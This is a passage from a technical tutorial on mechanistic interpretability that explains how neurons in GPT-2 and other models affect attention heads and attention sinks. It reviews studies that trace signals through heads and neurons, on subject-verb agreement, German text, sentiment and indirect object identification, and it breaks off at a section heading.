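If BOS contributes almost nothing to the head's output, raising attention to BOS from 0.5 to 0.9 makes that output about five times smaller. The mix of information from the other tokens stays the same only if the neuron changes all their attention scores by the same amount.

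Gurnee and colleagues show five more pairs of neurons and heads, including some in which the neuron activates the head instead. Three of the neurons are in layer 14 and act on the same head in layer 15, so the effect of removing one neuron may understate how much the head depends on this kind of input. Six pairs are enough to show that the mechanism exists in GPT-2 medium, but they give little evidence of how common it is. The neurons came from a search of output weights, so anyone using one as a starting neuron would still have to identify its read direction.

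The score uses only the key at BOS, so a neuron that raises every source's attention score by the same amount would also score highly, even though softmax cancels the change. Replacing k_BOS with the difference between k_BOS and the average key of other tokens would remove most of these false positives, but requires recording keys on some real text. Path ablation also identifies them, because it measures the attention weights after softmax.

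### Checking that the head is really off

A head that attends strongly to one token, called a sink, is not necessarily inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) distinguishes two uses of sinks in transformers that process images. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it suppresses the head's output. In the other, called broadcast, the sink's value vector is of ordinary size, and the head adds roughly the same vector at every position that attends to the sink.

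They also derived a limit on how large the sink's value can be if the head is off. Suppose the head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, the longest value vector has length V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The length of the sink's value can then be at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

For example, when a head gives the sink 90% of its attention and its longest value vector has length 10, its output can be zero only if the sink's value vector has a length of at most about 1.1.

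In the vision model DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found both suppressing and broadcast sinks. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the normal length, while a group in deeper layers had values of normal length and wrote nearly the same direction everywhere. Interventions supported the distinction. Setting a suppressing sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution was disruptive. A neuron that sends more attention to a broadcast sink changes what the head writes, so it would be wrong to call it a deactivation neuron.

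We don't know how often broadcast sinks occur in language models. The median of 19.4 suggests that most heads in GPT-2 medium use BOS to suppress their output, but some heads may differ. Layers can also differ. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured values in a model that takes images and text and produces actions. At layer 1, the BOS value had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. At layer 0, its length was 10.64, about half the image median of 20.43, so attending to BOS there would suppress the output much less.

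The choice of text also affects whether we detect a head's response to a neuron. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that three induction heads in GPT-2 small give BOS between 79% and 97% of their attention on ordinary text. On a repeating sequence of random tokens, induction heads attend mostly to the earlier copy. If we test a neuron's effect on such a head only with ordinary text, we could miss an effect that appears only when the text repeats. A signal that lowers a head's attention to the attention sink can also switch the head on, as happens in one circuit for in-context learning.

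### How GPT-2 forms its attention sink

Attention-deactivation neurons depend on a key at BOS that queries can easily match. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this easy match in the smallest GPT-2 model to a mechanism that uses both the query and the key side.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to each query and key, so that q_d = W_Q x_d + b_Q and k_s = W_K x_s + b_K. Leaving out the constant √d_h, the score has four terms:

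(W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_s) + (W_Q x_d) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K x_s) + b_Q · b_K.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source, so they cancel in softmax. The first term depends on both positions. The third depends only on the source, so it shifts that source's score equally for every destination. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in the deeper layers this third term is much larger at the first position than anywhere else, which makes most heads attend strongly to that position by default.

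The preference begins with the positional embedding, the learned vector that GPT-2 adds to the stream to mark each position. The first layer's MLP transforms the embedding for position 1 into a vector with three extreme entries, known as massive activations, at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Each is more than 15 standard deviations from the average. The product of the query bias and the key matrix is also unusually large at these coordinates, so the third term becomes very large when the two are multiplied.

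To isolate the positional signal, Ran-Milo and colleagues passed the positional embedding through the first MLP alone and added the result to the original embedding. At position 1, this vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the change that the positional embedding causes when the MLP also receives the token (cosine above 0.99). The median cosine fell to 0.76 when they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, so the simplified vector is a good but inexact approximation of what the layer writes.

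They tested the explanation on 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to position 1, across all heads in the deeper layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Share of original |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
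| Give position 1 the positional embedding of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed positional signals of positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap using the raw positional embeddings | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all positional embeddings | 0.099 | 17.5% |
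| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0% |

If these tokens spread their attention evenly over all available positions, position 1 would receive about 0.034. Swapping the processed positional signals therefore removes essentially all of the excess attention to position 1. Swapping the raw embeddings has almost no effect, so later heads must respond to what the MLP writes. The identity of the first token hardly matters, since the sink remains when that token's embedding is zero.

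The evidence for the query bias is weaker. Setting the bias to zero cuts attention to position 1 by more than half, but position 1 still receives about seven times what uniform attention would give it. Zeroing the key weights for the three coordinates also leaves a large sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components contribute but do not identify them. Skipping every MLP removes far more than the first layer's positional signal, so that test does not isolate the signal's effect.

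In the earlier formulas, the first-layer neurons contribute to the key at position 1. The query bias acts like a neuron that fires equally strongly at every destination, which gives attention to BOS a default level. A neuron such as the one in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium adds to the same query as the bias, so it may raise or lower attention to BOS from that level. This connection is plausible, but the two studies used different GPT-2 models and neither tested it directly.

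### Sinks in models with different components

The GPT-2 mechanism does not carry over unchanged to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to earlier work that found sinks in transformers without query biases, without MLPs, or without positional encodings. A model with no query bias could, for example, keep the residual stream nearly constant along some direction and let W_Q read it, which would have the same effect. The search for neurons that influence a sink therefore has to be repeated for each type of model.

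*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that the layer 3 MLP in LLaMa2 13B writes a very large vector at BOS. The vector lies almost entirely in directions that have little effect on the logits, and further experiments indicated that the model uses such signals mainly to attract attention. This looks like another key-side effect. A search based on the unembedding, like those in the previous section, would miss the neurons responsible.

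*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also attributes massive activations to MLPs, and reports that reducing the size of these activations generally weakened the sinks, though not very predictably. In Gemma 7B, the study found that the residual-stream vector at BOS is already long at the start and that the model shortens the vectors at the other positions, so neurons that enlarge the BOS vector are the wrong thing to look for in that model.

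Li tested the role of massive activations by fixing the three largest coordinates of the residual stream throughout the model, either at zero or at their median for each layer. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, and the attention BOS lost spread over the other positions. In GPT-2 small, attention to BOS barely changed, at 0.550 compared with 0.547. In Pythia-410m, it rose from 0.640 to 0.713. All three models became much worse at predicting text, while fixing random coordinates did little harm.

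The GPT-2 result is hard to reconcile with the table above, because Li used the same three coordinates, and zeroing their key weights reduced the sink by about a third. But zeroing the key weights changes only how heads form their keys, whereas fixing the coordinates changes the input to every later component. Fixing them also affects normalisation, because removing very large entries makes the remaining ones larger after the division, and this could restore attention to BOS. Li's experiment also used only eight sequences. For now, the safest reading is that these coordinates contribute to the sink in GPT-2 but are not essential to it, while Llama-3-8B depends on them heavily.

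### Ranking the heads for a chosen neuron

Gurnee and colleagues started from a head and looked for neurons that affect it. To trace forward, we start from a neuron and look for heads that it affects. For a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, there are 304 heads in later layers, and each can read the neuron's output in three ways. A computer can calculate all 912 effects quickly, but deciding which of them are large is harder.

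The value side can be analyzed from the weights alone, because W_O W_V w_out is a fixed vector for each head. Its length shows how much of the neuron's output the head could pass on, and its direction shows what that output would become. Analyzing the query side also requires keys from real text, unless BOS is the only source position of interest, and analyzing the key side requires queries. These keys and queries are best recorded on texts where the neuron fires, and used with the neuron's actual activations. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so the same neuron could turn a head off in some texts and on in others.

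Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights are not comparable between queries, and that there is no clearly correct way to normalise them. A query vector with a large norm makes every key-side effect look large. We can partly solve this by using softmax to convert each effect into the change it causes in the attention weights, then comparing those changes.

Another approach is to measure how much of w_out lies in the subspace a head can read, ignoring the size of the weights. In GPT-2 small, a head's query matrix reads a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a random direction would have about one twelfth of its squared length in that subspace. A much larger share for w_out would suggest that the head can read the neuron's output, but the weights there might still be too small to matter.

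Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared these two approaches for connections between heads. The older measure, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, is

‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ ‖W‖),

where W is the earlier head's OV matrix, W′ is a QK or OV matrix of the later head, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A few directions with very large weights can dominate this score. It also changes when researchers simplify the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour the same. The projection kernel instead adds up the overlap between the directions that one head writes and the directions that the other reads, giving every direction equal importance.

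In a small two-layer model, the projection kernel was high for both connections between the strongest induction head and the two heads that copy information from the previous token, while the composition score was high for only one. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, rankings by the two measures were similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. These are the pairs a researcher would want to follow up, so a shortlist based on one measure could omit important heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied only heads, but the same problem probably affects neurons.

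No such ranking shows which heads are necessary for the model. Li used a wide range of summaries of each head's weights and attention patterns to try to predict the effect of ablating it, and failed in all three models. The rankings are useful for deciding which connections to test. Newer methods divide a head's scores into contributions from learned features instead of neurons, but their results need testing in the same way.

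### What complicates the weight calculation

The formulas above leave out layer normalisation. We can fold its mean subtraction and learned scaling factors, γ, into the neuron's output by replacing w_out with

w′ = γ × (w_out − mean of w_out), entry by entry.

Each formula must then also be divided by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries at the position where the neuron fires. At the first position in GPT-2, the massive activations make σ very large, so an ordinary neuron that fires there has much less effect on the key than you would calculate from the raw weights. The neuron's output also changes σ, but the calculation usually treats σ as fixed. This approximation is reasonable for a small write but not for a neuron with very large output weights.

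Layer normalisation in GPT-2 also adds a learned constant vector, which acts as a second query bias once multiplied by W_Q. This could account for some of the attention sink that remains when the explicit query bias is zero, unless the researcher has already combined the two biases.

Rotary position encoding makes the query and key sides harder to analyze because it rotates queries and keys, so a neuron's effect on a score depends on the distance between the two positions. Suppose a neuron raises the score for some source through one pair of coordinates when the relative rotation is zero. At 90 degrees this contribution disappears, and at 180 degrees it lowers the score. In such a model, a neuron has no single query-side score for BOS, so we have to calculate its effect at each distance.

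This problem does not affect the value side, because rotary encoding does not rotate values. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. Pythia-160M rotates a quarter of the coordinates, so the original formula still holds for the rest, while Llama-3-8B rotates all of them.

Some newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalise each query and key again before taking their dot product. The effect of adding u = a W_Q w_out to a query q then depends on the query that is already there. Leaving out the learned scaling factors, a small addition changes the normalised query in proportion to

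(u − the part of u that points along q) / ‖q‖.

In such a model, a neuron that writes along the existing query has almost no effect, whereas in GPT-2 it would sharpen the head's attention by making the query longer. Normalising the keys also limits the effect of a massive activation, because a key can no longer get an extreme score from its length alone and has to point in the right direction.

In many current models, several heads share keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. A neuron that changes a key or value changes it for all four, even if only one of them responds strongly. The four heads still have separate query and output matrices, so a researcher has to calculate the neuron's effect on each head separately. Editing the shared key would not isolate the neuron's connection to a single head.

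Finally, other components may alter the neuron's output before a later head reads it. This is least likely when the head is in the next layer, as with neuron 3594 and four of the five further pairs that Gurnee and colleagues show. In the fifth pair, the neuron is in layer 20 and the head is in layer 22, so some of the heads and neurons in layer 21 may remove the signal first. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons that write against their own read direction, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices that tend to reverse what they read. Both could delete information from the stream.

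Ablating the neuron throughout the model gives its total effect, including indirect effects through intermediate components. If the direct calculation predicts that a head will attend more to BOS but the head attends less when the neuron fires, an intermediate component is probably responsible. It may be a neuron at the same position, or a head that has moved the signal to another position and changed its direction.

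## Following the signal through a head to what it affects next

A head that copies information from the position where a neuron fired does not pass on the neuron's write direction unchanged. It multiplies w_out by its OV matrix and writes the result,

u = W_OV w_out,

at the destination, scaled by the neuron's activation and the attention weight. The new direction u may be close to w_out, opposite to it or unrelated to it. To follow the signal past the head, a researcher has to find what reads u at the destination. The original w_out is still in the stream at the source position, where other heads and neurons may use it differently.

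If the neuron changes where the head attends, there is no fixed u. The head's output then draws more on some positions and less on others, so the change in output depends on the rest of the text. A researcher can instead record the head's output with and without the neuron's contribution and follow the difference.

### What can read the new direction

There are three places to look:

- The logits. At the last position, the dot product of u with the difference between two tokens' rows of the unembedding gives the direct effect on the model's choice between them.
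- Later neurons at the destination. The dot product of u with w_in gives the virtual weight. A gated neuron also needs the dot product with w_gate, because the head may open the gate, set the sign or do both.
- Later heads. The signal can enter their queries, keys and values just as the neuron's output entered the first head, and may move to yet another position.

Virtual weights alone can give the wrong ranking. Leaving out normalisation, the starting neuron's contribution to the input of a later neuron B is

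activation × attention weight × (w_in(B) · u).

Suppose the starting neuron has an activation of 3. One head gives the neuron's position 80% of its attention and has a virtual weight of 0.2 to neuron B. Another head gives it 5% and has a virtual weight of 1. The first head contributes 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48 and the second head contributes 3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, so the path with the smaller virtual weight contributes about three times as much. When several neurons read from the same head at the same position, they share the same activation and attention weight, so virtual weights are enough to compare their inputs.

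A large input to a neuron may have little effect. If neuron B is far below the point at which it fires, adding 0.48 to its input changes almost nothing. Gradients help because they measure how much the final output changes when an activation changes slightly. Arora and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the gap between the two verbs' logits with respect to that activation. When they calculate the gradient, they hold fixed the attention weights, the divisor in the normalisation step and the part of the activation function that opens or closes the gate. One backward pass then scores every neuron.

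Because attention is held fixed, the score includes what a neuron sends through a head's values but leaves out its effect on queries and keys. If a neuron works by turning a head off, the score doesn't count that effect, so the calculations in the previous section are still necessary.

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 used different methods to trace signals between heads, neurons and the output. Their results are early and come from small models, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters.

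### Subject number in Gemma 2B

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how Google's 18-layer Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject. A typical prompt is "The executive that embarrassed the manager", which should be followed by "has", or by "have" if "executive" is changed to "executives". They built similar pairs in Spanish, using GPT-4 to generate the nouns and verbs.

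In activation patching experiments, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head at the last position on the gap between the two verbs' logits. Head 4 in layer 17 also pushed towards the correct verb, while head 7 in the same layer pushed towards the wrong one. The same heads stood out in Spanish.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then multiplied each component's output by the unembedding to see which ones affected the logits directly. Most of the direct effect in English came from the MLPs in layers 13 to 16, especially layer 13. In that layer, neuron 2069 contributed the most. This gated neuron promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular ones such as "is" and "has" when it is negative.

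In Gemma, a layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before its MLP reads from it, so the layer 13 head's output can affect neuron 2069 in the same layer. The dot product of that output with the neuron's w_in was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, which matches the verbs the neuron promotes. The responses of three layer 16 neurons to the head's output also depended on subject number.

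Neuron 1138 in layer 17 shows why both read directions, w_gate and w_in, matter. For singular subjects, the head's output has a negative dot product with w_gate, so the gate stays closed. For plural subjects, the gate opens and the dot product with w_in is negative, so the neuron subtracts its write direction from the residual stream. This promotes plural verbs in several non-English languages, including Italian and Spanish.

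Ferrando and Costa-jussà used principal component analysis on the head's outputs to find the direction that carries subject number. The first component, the direction along which the outputs vary most, clearly separated singular from plural subjects. They took this direction from 50 English examples, scaled it to the length of the head's output and added it to that output in Spanish sentences. On average, adding the direction switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other top predictions mostly stayed the same.

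This trace worked from both ends, using patching to find the head, output weights to find the neurons, and dot products to connect them. The steering experiment is good evidence that later components use the subject-number direction, but the added vector was as long as the head's entire output, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is when the signal along that direction is its normal size. Because steering also changed the input to every later component, the evidence for the specific link from the head to neuron 2069 is the dot products. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report these only for w_in, so they don't show what controls that neuron's gate.

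The source of the head's information is also uncertain. The head attends broadly across the sentence, and patching showed that "that" and "embarrassed" had already received information from the subject in the middle layers. The head may therefore read the subject's number from those words rather than from the noun itself.

A few neurons may account for the largest direct effects but not the whole behaviour. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly on 40 held-out pairs for each of four sentence types. Ablating only those neurons also removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The two studies used different models and criteria, so their counts are not directly comparable, but 200 neurons is still too many to trace comfortably by hand.

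### Heads that activate next-token neurons

A neuron whose write direction matches one token is a natural place to start a backward trace, because its effect on the output is already fairly clear. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* calls these "next-token neurons" and examines which heads activate them in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and in Pythia 160M and 1.4B.

For each neuron, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and kept the 20 that activated it most. They then cut words from the start of each prompt as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. This left short phrases such as "while baseball stadiums can come and" for a neuron that predicts "go".

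They then took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's w_in. A head counted as active on a prompt if this dot product was more than two standard deviations above the mean. They kept only heads active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts. A head that is active on all of them may be important, but it cannot help distinguish the contexts in which the neuron fires.

Some heads had recognisable specialities. One activated the "as" neuron after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such" or "so long". Two heads activated the same "number" neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, one for rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other for identification numbers ("passport number"). The neuron's output weights do not show this difference, so a researcher has to look at its inputs to find it.

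To describe the heads automatically, the researchers gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and asked it to explain the difference. They then asked GPT-4 to use only its explanation to predict whether the head would be active on ten new prompts. The score was the average of two accuracies, one for the prompts GPT-4 labelled active and one for those it labelled inactive. The study calls these true positive and true negative rates, but its formula calculates the accuracies described here. Guessing would score about 0.5.

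The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575. Explanations written from 10 and 30 prompts scored 0.571 and 0.565, so more examples did not help. The scores were higher than a random baseline in every model, and the difference was statistically significant, but the typical explanation was only slightly better than guessing. Some explanations scored much higher, although with ten test prompts a single mistake can change the score considerably.

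GPT-4 had particular trouble explaining heads that were active when a phrase repeated, as induction heads are. Each prompt repeated a different phrase, so the prompts that activated a head had no words in common. GPT-4 tended to describe these heads too broadly or attribute their activity to prompt length, which was partly a result of how the researchers had shortened the prompts. The low average may therefore reflect the method of explanation as well as the heads.

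The researchers also set each head's output to zero. In the three GPT-2 models, this lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active. The difference was statistically significant, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ in the small model to 10⁻²³ in the large one, but the drop in probability was small. This may be because similar heads activated the same neurons or because later heads compensated.

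These results show that the heads matter somewhat for the predicted tokens and that their outputs align with the neurons' read directions. But zeroing a head removes its effect on every later component, so the heads' effect on those tokens could pass through components other than those neurons. The prompts were also the ones that activated each neuron most, so the heads may matter less when the neurons' activations are more typical.

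### The German context neuron in Pythia

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) traced forward from a neuron that responds to German text. The study used Pythia 70M, one of the smallest Pythia models, and German and English proceedings of the European Parliament.

Neuron 669 in layer 3 was found by training a simple classifier on each neuron's activation alone, with a single threshold between English and German. Its classifier had the best F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, at 0.97 out of 1. Fixing the neuron's activation at its average for English text raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on German text by more than 10%, a large effect for a single neuron.

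Quirke and colleagues then divided the effect into two parts:

1. For the direct effect, they recorded the activations of all later components in a normal run. They ran the model again with the neuron ablated but restored those recorded activations, so the ablation could reach the logits only through the residual stream.
2. For the indirect effect, they recorded the later activations with the neuron ablated and copied them into a run with the neuron intact. Only the changes in later components could then affect the logits.

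Both effects were large on German text. The direct effect occurs because the neuron's write direction raises the logits of common German tokens and, on average, barely changes those of common English ones. To explain the indirect effect, Quirke and colleagues looked for trigrams, sequences of three tokens, whose prediction depends on the neuron. They selected trigrams that the intact model predicted well, for which ablation made the prediction much worse and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They tested each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens, to check that the prediction did not depend on the other words in the original sentence.

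Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the resulting 189 trigrams, mainly through the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues conclude that later MLP layers recognise German sequences and continue them only if the German neuron is active. They suggest this reduces interference, because a German sequence detector might otherwise respond partly to unrelated text.

A detector could combine the two signals with a threshold. If it fires only when its input exceeds 1, and the words and the German neuron each contribute 0.7, then removing either signal removes the detector's entire output. If we measured each signal's share by ablation, each would seem responsible for 100% of the effect.

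The start of this trace, the neuron's importance, and the split between direct and indirect effects are well established. The later links are less precise. The indirect effect includes attention heads as well as MLPs, and the features that detect trigrams do not line up with individual neurons, so the trace cannot continue from a second neuron. Quirke and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose trigrams that depend strongly on the neuron, and they do not claim that German trigrams in general work this way.

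They did not trace what activates the German neuron either. Gibson's analysis looks at what activates first-layer neurons, but in a different model, GPT-2 small.

Quirke and colleagues also followed the neuron through training. By checkpoint 13 it had an F1 score of 0.9, but at checkpoint 20 ablating it increased the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The model had learned the trigrams early and at first predicted them without relying on the neuron. Across training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point, but most had no noticeable effect on the loss. A neuron chosen as a starting point can therefore detect something very accurately before the rest of the model makes much use of it, and many such neurons may never become important.

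### Sentiment and its summary at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) began by using simple film reviews to find a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, five methods found similar directions, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them.

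One experiment tested whether the model uses the sentiment direction by replacing only the residual stream's component along it with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment. In Pythia 1.4B, the best direction reversed the model's judgement on all the simple reviews. On real phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film reviews, it reversed 53.5% of judgements, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The direction therefore matters in natural text, but accounts for less of the model's behaviour there than in the simple reviews.

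Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit backward in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They patched the direct path from each head to the final output and kept the heads for which this changed the gap between positive and negative words by at least 5%. This left four heads in layers 8 to 10. Three attended mainly to the adjective and verb, as expected. Head 5 in layer 8 attended mainly to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and one of the other three also attended to it.

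They then patched the paths into the two heads that read from "movie", and found that two heads in layer 7 attend to the adjective and verb and write information at that position. Patching these paths changed the gap by 7% and 4%. Some late heads therefore read the sentiment words directly, while others read a summary that earlier heads have written at "movie". Lowering the threshold added three weaker heads, for a total of nine.

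Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb tested it as a whole. Changing only the sentiment direction reduced the gap by 54.8% and reversed 58.3% of predictions, compared with 75% and 97% for changing every direction. Sentiment accounts for most of the information the circuit takes from those words, but other directions also matter.

The summaries were more important in Pythia 2.8B, when it processed stories about two people. One person loves parties and the other hates them, both receive an invitation, and the model must predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, as in "John hates parties,". These heads wrote to the positions of John's name when it appeared again and of the word "feels", where later heads read the information.

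Tigges and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and changed the values at different positions. Changing both the phrases and the commas after them reduced the logit gap by 75%. Changing only the phrases reduced it by 38%, and changing only the commas reduced it by 37%. The commas therefore carried about as much of the relevant information as the phrases they followed.

The model relied more on punctuation as more irrelevant text followed it. Each phrase ended with a full stop. With no irrelevant text after the full stops, changing them had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

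They also tested real reviews, using only examples that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly.

| Change to the model | Fall in logit gap | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 100% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Replace the whole vector at commas with its average | 17% | 81% |

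Removing random directions at every token changed both accuracy and the logit gap by less than 1%. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later version of the work, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) emphasise that commas account for close to half of the loss of accuracy, but commas account for only about a quarter of the fall in the logit gap. The logit gap is probably a better measure of how much information passes through the commas, because accuracy changes only when examples cross the boundary between positive and negative.

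This evidence is stronger than the dot products in the Gemma study because path patching tested several links separately. The account is still incomplete, because Tigges and colleagues only partly identified which heads write the summaries at commas, and they focused on attention heads without examining most of the MLPs.

In an appendix, they traced backward from neuron 1605 in layer 3 of GPT-2 small, which fires on "hesitate" after a negation and whose write direction lies close to the sentiment direction. They compared the neuron's input on "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate", and measured how much each earlier component contributed to the difference. The largest contributions came from one head in layer 1, two heads in layer 3 and the layer 2 MLP. The layer 1 head attends from "hesitate" to "not", but does not attend to "always" in the same way. Only a few neurons in the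 layer 2 MLP mattered, including one that fires on words such as "not" and "don't".

This trace connects the starting neuron to the negation that feeds it and the sentiment direction it writes. This connection may be part of how GPT-2 handles phrases in which a negative word has a positive meaning. In 27 examples of negation, the stream's value along the sentiment direction at the negated word changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction. But the trace used contributions from one pair of prompts, without ablating the components, so Tigges and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal.

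### When to stop

A trace can always continue, because every component has some connection to many later ones. A researcher therefore needs to decide in advance what would justify another step.

One reason to stop following a path is that its remaining effect is small compared with the starting neuron's total effect. If each of three links carries 30% of the signal, the full path carries only 2.7%. In the sentiment study, lowering the stopping threshold from 5% increased the number of heads in the circuit from six to nine. An effect no larger than that of random directions is not worth following. Positive and negative contributions also need to be examined separately. In Gemma, one layer 17 head supports the correct verb and another opposes it, so their combined effect could look small even if both matter.

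Following individual components also stops being useful when the signal spreads over many of them. A researcher can rank the components by contribution and count how many it takes to account for, say, 80% of the effect. It makes sense to examine each one if there are five, but if there are several hundred, it is better to measure the stream along a shared direction, as Tigges and colleagues did, or to look for a different unit of analysis. For the German trigram detectors, following individual components stopped being useful immediately after the starting neuron.

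The third reason is that the calculation is no longer approximately linear. We can check this by halving and doubling what a head writes and seeing whether the later effect changes in proportion. It may not if the head affects both read directions of a gated neuron. When the gate is well open and both inputs come mostly from the head, doubling the head's output roughly quadruples the neuron's activation. Thresholds and changes in attention can also keep the effect from changing in proportion.

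Nonlinearity can also affect the direction itself. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) found that sentiment vectors capture patterns that generalise well, but that the assumption of linearity holds only approximately. A direction may therefore work well for moderate differences in sentiment and less well for extreme ones. When the linear calculation's predictions no longer match the running model's behaviour, adding more virtual weights to the path will not make the explanation more accurate.

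## Testing a traced path by intervention

A virtual weight is the same for every text because it comes from weights that do not change after training, so it cannot show whether the model uses a connection on a particular prompt. On that prompt, the starting neuron may be inactive, the head may already give nearly all its attention to one position, or a later component may cancel the result. The overlap may also be interference. Even in GPT-2 small, far more pairs of neurons overlap than a single behaviour is likely to need. A large virtual weight is a reason to test a connection by changing what passes along it while the model runs.

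### Path patching a single link

Path patching changes only one connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The altered prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

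Wang and colleagues traced links between attention heads. For a link from a neuron to a head's query, the procedure is:

1. Write an original prompt and an altered one with the same number of tokens, differing only in the information that the path is supposed to carry. Run the model on both and store the activations.
2. Find the change in the neuron's activation. If it is 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by −3 × w_out.
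3. Add this change to the head's stored input from the original run. Recompute the normalisation and the head's query, but leave its keys and values as they were.
4. Run the model on the original prompt again with the new query in place, and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Measure the change in the head's attention and in the gap between the two answers' logits. Average over many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

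Suppose the neuron adds 0.3 to one position's attention score per unit of activation, and the only other position has a score of 0. The patch lowers the first score from 1.2 to 0.3, which reduces that position's share of the attention from 0.77 to 0.57. Step 4 then tests whether this drop affects the prediction. To test the key or value instead, the researcher edits the head's input at the attended position and recomputes only that projection.

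Step 3 keeps everything between the neuron and the head fixed. Wang and colleagues froze only the other attention heads and recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct effects" include routes through MLPs. To test a virtual weight, a researcher should freeze the MLPs as well.

When several attention heads share the same keys, the effect of changing a key can still be tested on one head at a time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, recomputes one head's attention scores with the altered keys while the other three heads in the group still use the original keys.

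Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. Patching the direct paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct name. These heads, called "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy it. The researchers then patched paths into the name movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four paths together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

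This shows that the links matter, but not what information they carry. Wang and colleagues therefore built prompts that changed the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence separately, and patched in the four heads' outputs. The logit gap was approximately

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where "position" is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reverse, and "name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error was 7% of the original gap. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and which name it was matters less.

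### Choosing a replacement value

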